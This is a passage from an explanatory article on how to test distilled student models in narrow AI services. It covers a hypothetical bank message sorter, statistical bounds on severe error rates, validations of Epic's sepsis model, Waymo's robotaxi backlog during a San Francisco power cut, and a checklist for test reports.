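A condition can also stop screening out the inputs it screened out during testing. If the bank moves the acquired customers into its own app, their messages will pass the login check even though their wording is still unfamiliar to the student, so the bank needs the last row as well as the first. Aviation researchers have begun to build monitors of this kind, and *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* reports a flight test of one.

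### Where failures can move

Customers can write about anything, even if the sorter has only a few classes. Someone might use the app to report a threat against a branch, and the sorter would have no suitable class for it. Narrowing the task leaves more of the possible messages outside it.

The bank can also narrow the inputs, for example by having customers choose a topic from a menu before they type and showing an emergency number on the same screen. How well this works depends on how much control the operator has over the inputs. A camera above a conveyor belt records little except what workers put on the belt, so testers can cover its inputs fairly well. The bank has far less control over what customers type into an open text box, so I think the sceptics' objection still applies there.

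The scope detector is also a model with weaknesses, so the bank has to test it too. But it can be useful without being nearly perfect. Suppose 5% of messages are out of scope, and 30% of those would cause severe harm if a team treated them as ordinary requests. Without a detector, severe errors would affect 1.5% of all messages. A detector that catches 80% of out-of-scope messages would reduce this to 0.3% if it caught the harmful ones as often as the rest. It may catch fewer of them, since detectors tend to miss messages that resemble supported requests. The bank should therefore count severe errors for the detector and student working together, instead of multiplying rates measured separately. Staff can label a random sample of the messages that get through, so the checking doesn't have to go on forever.

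Dividing work among several services can create failures that no single service's test would reveal. Suppose a customer writes that someone has stolen their card and spent £300 with it. The sorter can assign only one class and assigns "lost card". The lost-card service blocks the card, but nobody disputes the payment, even though both services would pass their own tests.

Small error rates also add up. If a case passes through five services, each with a severe error rate of 0.1%, up to 0.5% of cases could go severely wrong even if every hand-off works. Each service after the first also receives the previous one's mistakes, which its own test set may not include.

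A single general model can overlook half of a message too, and it may leave no record of where it went wrong. With separate services, the bank can read what passed between them and find the step that failed. The bank can also test whole cases, from the first message to the final outcome. These tests are slower and more open-ended than tests of the sorter, so a narrow task saves much less work in testing the whole system than in testing its parts.

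### What 3,000 tests without a severe error can prove

If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

With 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.1%. If the sorter handles 1,000 messages a day, it could still make one severe error a day.

One severe error in the test would raise the bound to about 0.16%. If the bank then fixed that error and the student passed on the same 3,000 messages, the bank still couldn't claim 0.1%, because it had changed the student to suit the test. The tests must also be independent. Ten paraphrases each of 300 messages make 3,000 tests, but if the student handles all the paraphrases of a message alike, they count as only 300, and the bound is 1%.

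The bound also applies only to messages from the same distribution as the test. Suppose all 3,000 came from the bank's own customers, but 2% of live messages come from a new source, and 20% of those go severely wrong. The overall rate is

r = (1 − s) · r₁ + s · r₂

where s is the new source's share of messages, and r₁ and r₂ are the severe error rates for the old and new sources. The new source alone contributes 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4%, four times the bound from the test. More messages from the old source would never reveal this, whereas 14 from the new source would have a 96% chance of including at least one severe error.

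If the bank tested 59 messages from the new source and found no severe errors, it could put an upper bound of 5% on r₂, which would limit severe errors from that source to 0.1% of all messages. A few small tests on different sources can therefore be more useful than one large test on a familiar source.

The bank can't do this for a source it doesn't know about. If it audits 200 random live messages a week, it has a 55% chance of finding one of these errors in the first week and a 96% chance within four weeks. By the end of the fourth week, the service will have made about 112 severe errors.

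Far lower error rates would take too long to confirm with this kind of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered safety-critical software with a target of one failure in a billion hours. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that would take 3 billion hours of realistic testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

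They also asked what a clean record predicts. Suppose that before testing, the bank considers every value of p equally likely. After n tests without a severe error, the chance of another m without one is

∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After 3,000 clean tests, the chance of another 3,000 is therefore about one half. Littlewood and Strigini derived the equivalent result for hours of operation. Other evidence can justify more confidence, but they argued that neither good development practice nor several separately written versions of a program could close the gap for such extreme targets.

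This matters less for the sorter than for aircraft software, because staff can correct most of its mistakes. But if the bank wanted no more than one severe error in a million messages, it would need to test 3 million messages without a severe error. The student could process them with little compute, but somebody would have to determine the right answer for each message.

### A sepsis model in new hospitals

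Epic Systems, a US healthcare software company, sells a model whose only job is to score hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a severe response to infection that can damage organs. The first version was a fairly simple statistical model, not a distilled student, so its history is evidence about narrow services rather than distillation.

In 2021, researchers tested Epic's sepsis prediction tool on almost 40,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUROC of 0.63 (guessing gives 0.5), compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

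Much of the difference came from how the two groups defined the task, which could still be tested in the wrong way even though it was stated and had a single numerical output. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and left out alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the one that mattered to patients.

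The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Clinicians still gave about 60% of the missed patients antibiotics in time, so the hospital as a whole failed only the remaining 680 or so. The model flagged another 183 patients whose antibiotics were late, which means it identified about a fifth of the patients who most needed a warning. The many false alerts came from both the model, which ranked patients poorly, and the cut-off, which let through more alerts than staff could usefully check.

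Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems after each had fine-tuned it on local records.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
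| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were now close to the outside results. But a hospital can't rely on another's cut-off. Emory's cut-off of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan, where the right cut-off was 14.

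The last row shows the effect of an ODD. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 70% of the sepsis patients remained, so catching 60% of them means catching only 42% of the total. Excluding the others is a fair way to test the model inside its ODD, but the hospital still has to find them by other means.

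The choice of what to score can also change the result. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version when scored by whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when scored by individual prediction. Scored by individual prediction, the model gave about 24 false alerts for every true one.

### Driverless taxis in a power cut

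Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training large teacher models and distilling them into students small enough to run in its cars. A separate onboard system then checks the routes that the student proposes. In August, Waymo (2026) still described using teacher–student models and argued against relying on a single network that turns camera images directly into steering. By then the company had driven 200 million miles without a driver, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

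On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests created a backlog and left some cars waiting in the road.

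In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. There were no notable problems in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed their usual level, and Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it. The total includes stops for ordinary traffic, so it overstates the number of cars that were waiting for remote staff.

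On this account, the main failure was in the system as a whole rather than in the individual cars. The cars could usually handle a dark signal. Asking for help when unsure is a reasonable rule for one car, but it stopped working when hundreds of cars followed it at once. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue. Testing one car at one dark junction, even thousands of times, wouldn't reveal this backlog.

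The cars' software contributed by requesting confirmation at junctions it could probably have crossed without help. Waymo has since given the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they send fewer requests, and set up an alert for sudden rises in requests. The communications link may also have been a weak point, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks.

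The consequences are in some dispute. Waymo told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing, officials showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026).

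None of these accounts compares the students with their teachers, so the incident doesn't show that distillation made the cars less reliable. It is still directly relevant to the bank's cascade, because a fraud wave or an app failure could make the student defer thousands of messages in an hour. The bank should test whether the teacher and staff can keep up.

### What a test report must state

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for regulators to ask about an AI system, including what people should not use it for and whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions. It also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself. For a distilled student, a test report should state:

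- Which versions of the student, teacher, detector, prompts and cut-offs the testers used. Retraining can change behaviour under shift even when the ordinary score stays the same.
- What the service is for, which conditions make up its ODD, and what happens to an input outside them.
- Where the test inputs came from, when people wrote them, how many came from each source, and whether either model could have seen them in training.
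- Who decided the right answers, by what definition, and whether they could see a model's answer first.
- Whether one test is a message, a customer or a whole case, and how many of the tests are independent.
- How the student and teacher did on the same inputs, separately for each source and class, with margins of error and the number of inputs that only one of them got right.
- How the results varied between training runs, and how a same-size model without a teacher did, if the report blames or credits distillation.
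- Which errors count as severe, how many occurred, and the upper bound on their rate for each source.
- How well confidence matched accuracy on each source, and how many errors the student made above the cut-off.
- What share of out-of-scope inputs the detector caught, and what share of its flags would be right at the rate expected in use.
- What side effects the testers looked for outside the task, if the student writes free text.
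- How the whole service performed, including hand-offs, and how many deferrals an hour the teacher and staff can handle.
- What the operator will monitor after launch, what result will trigger action, and who can switch the student off.
- Which foreseeable inputs and conditions nobody tested.
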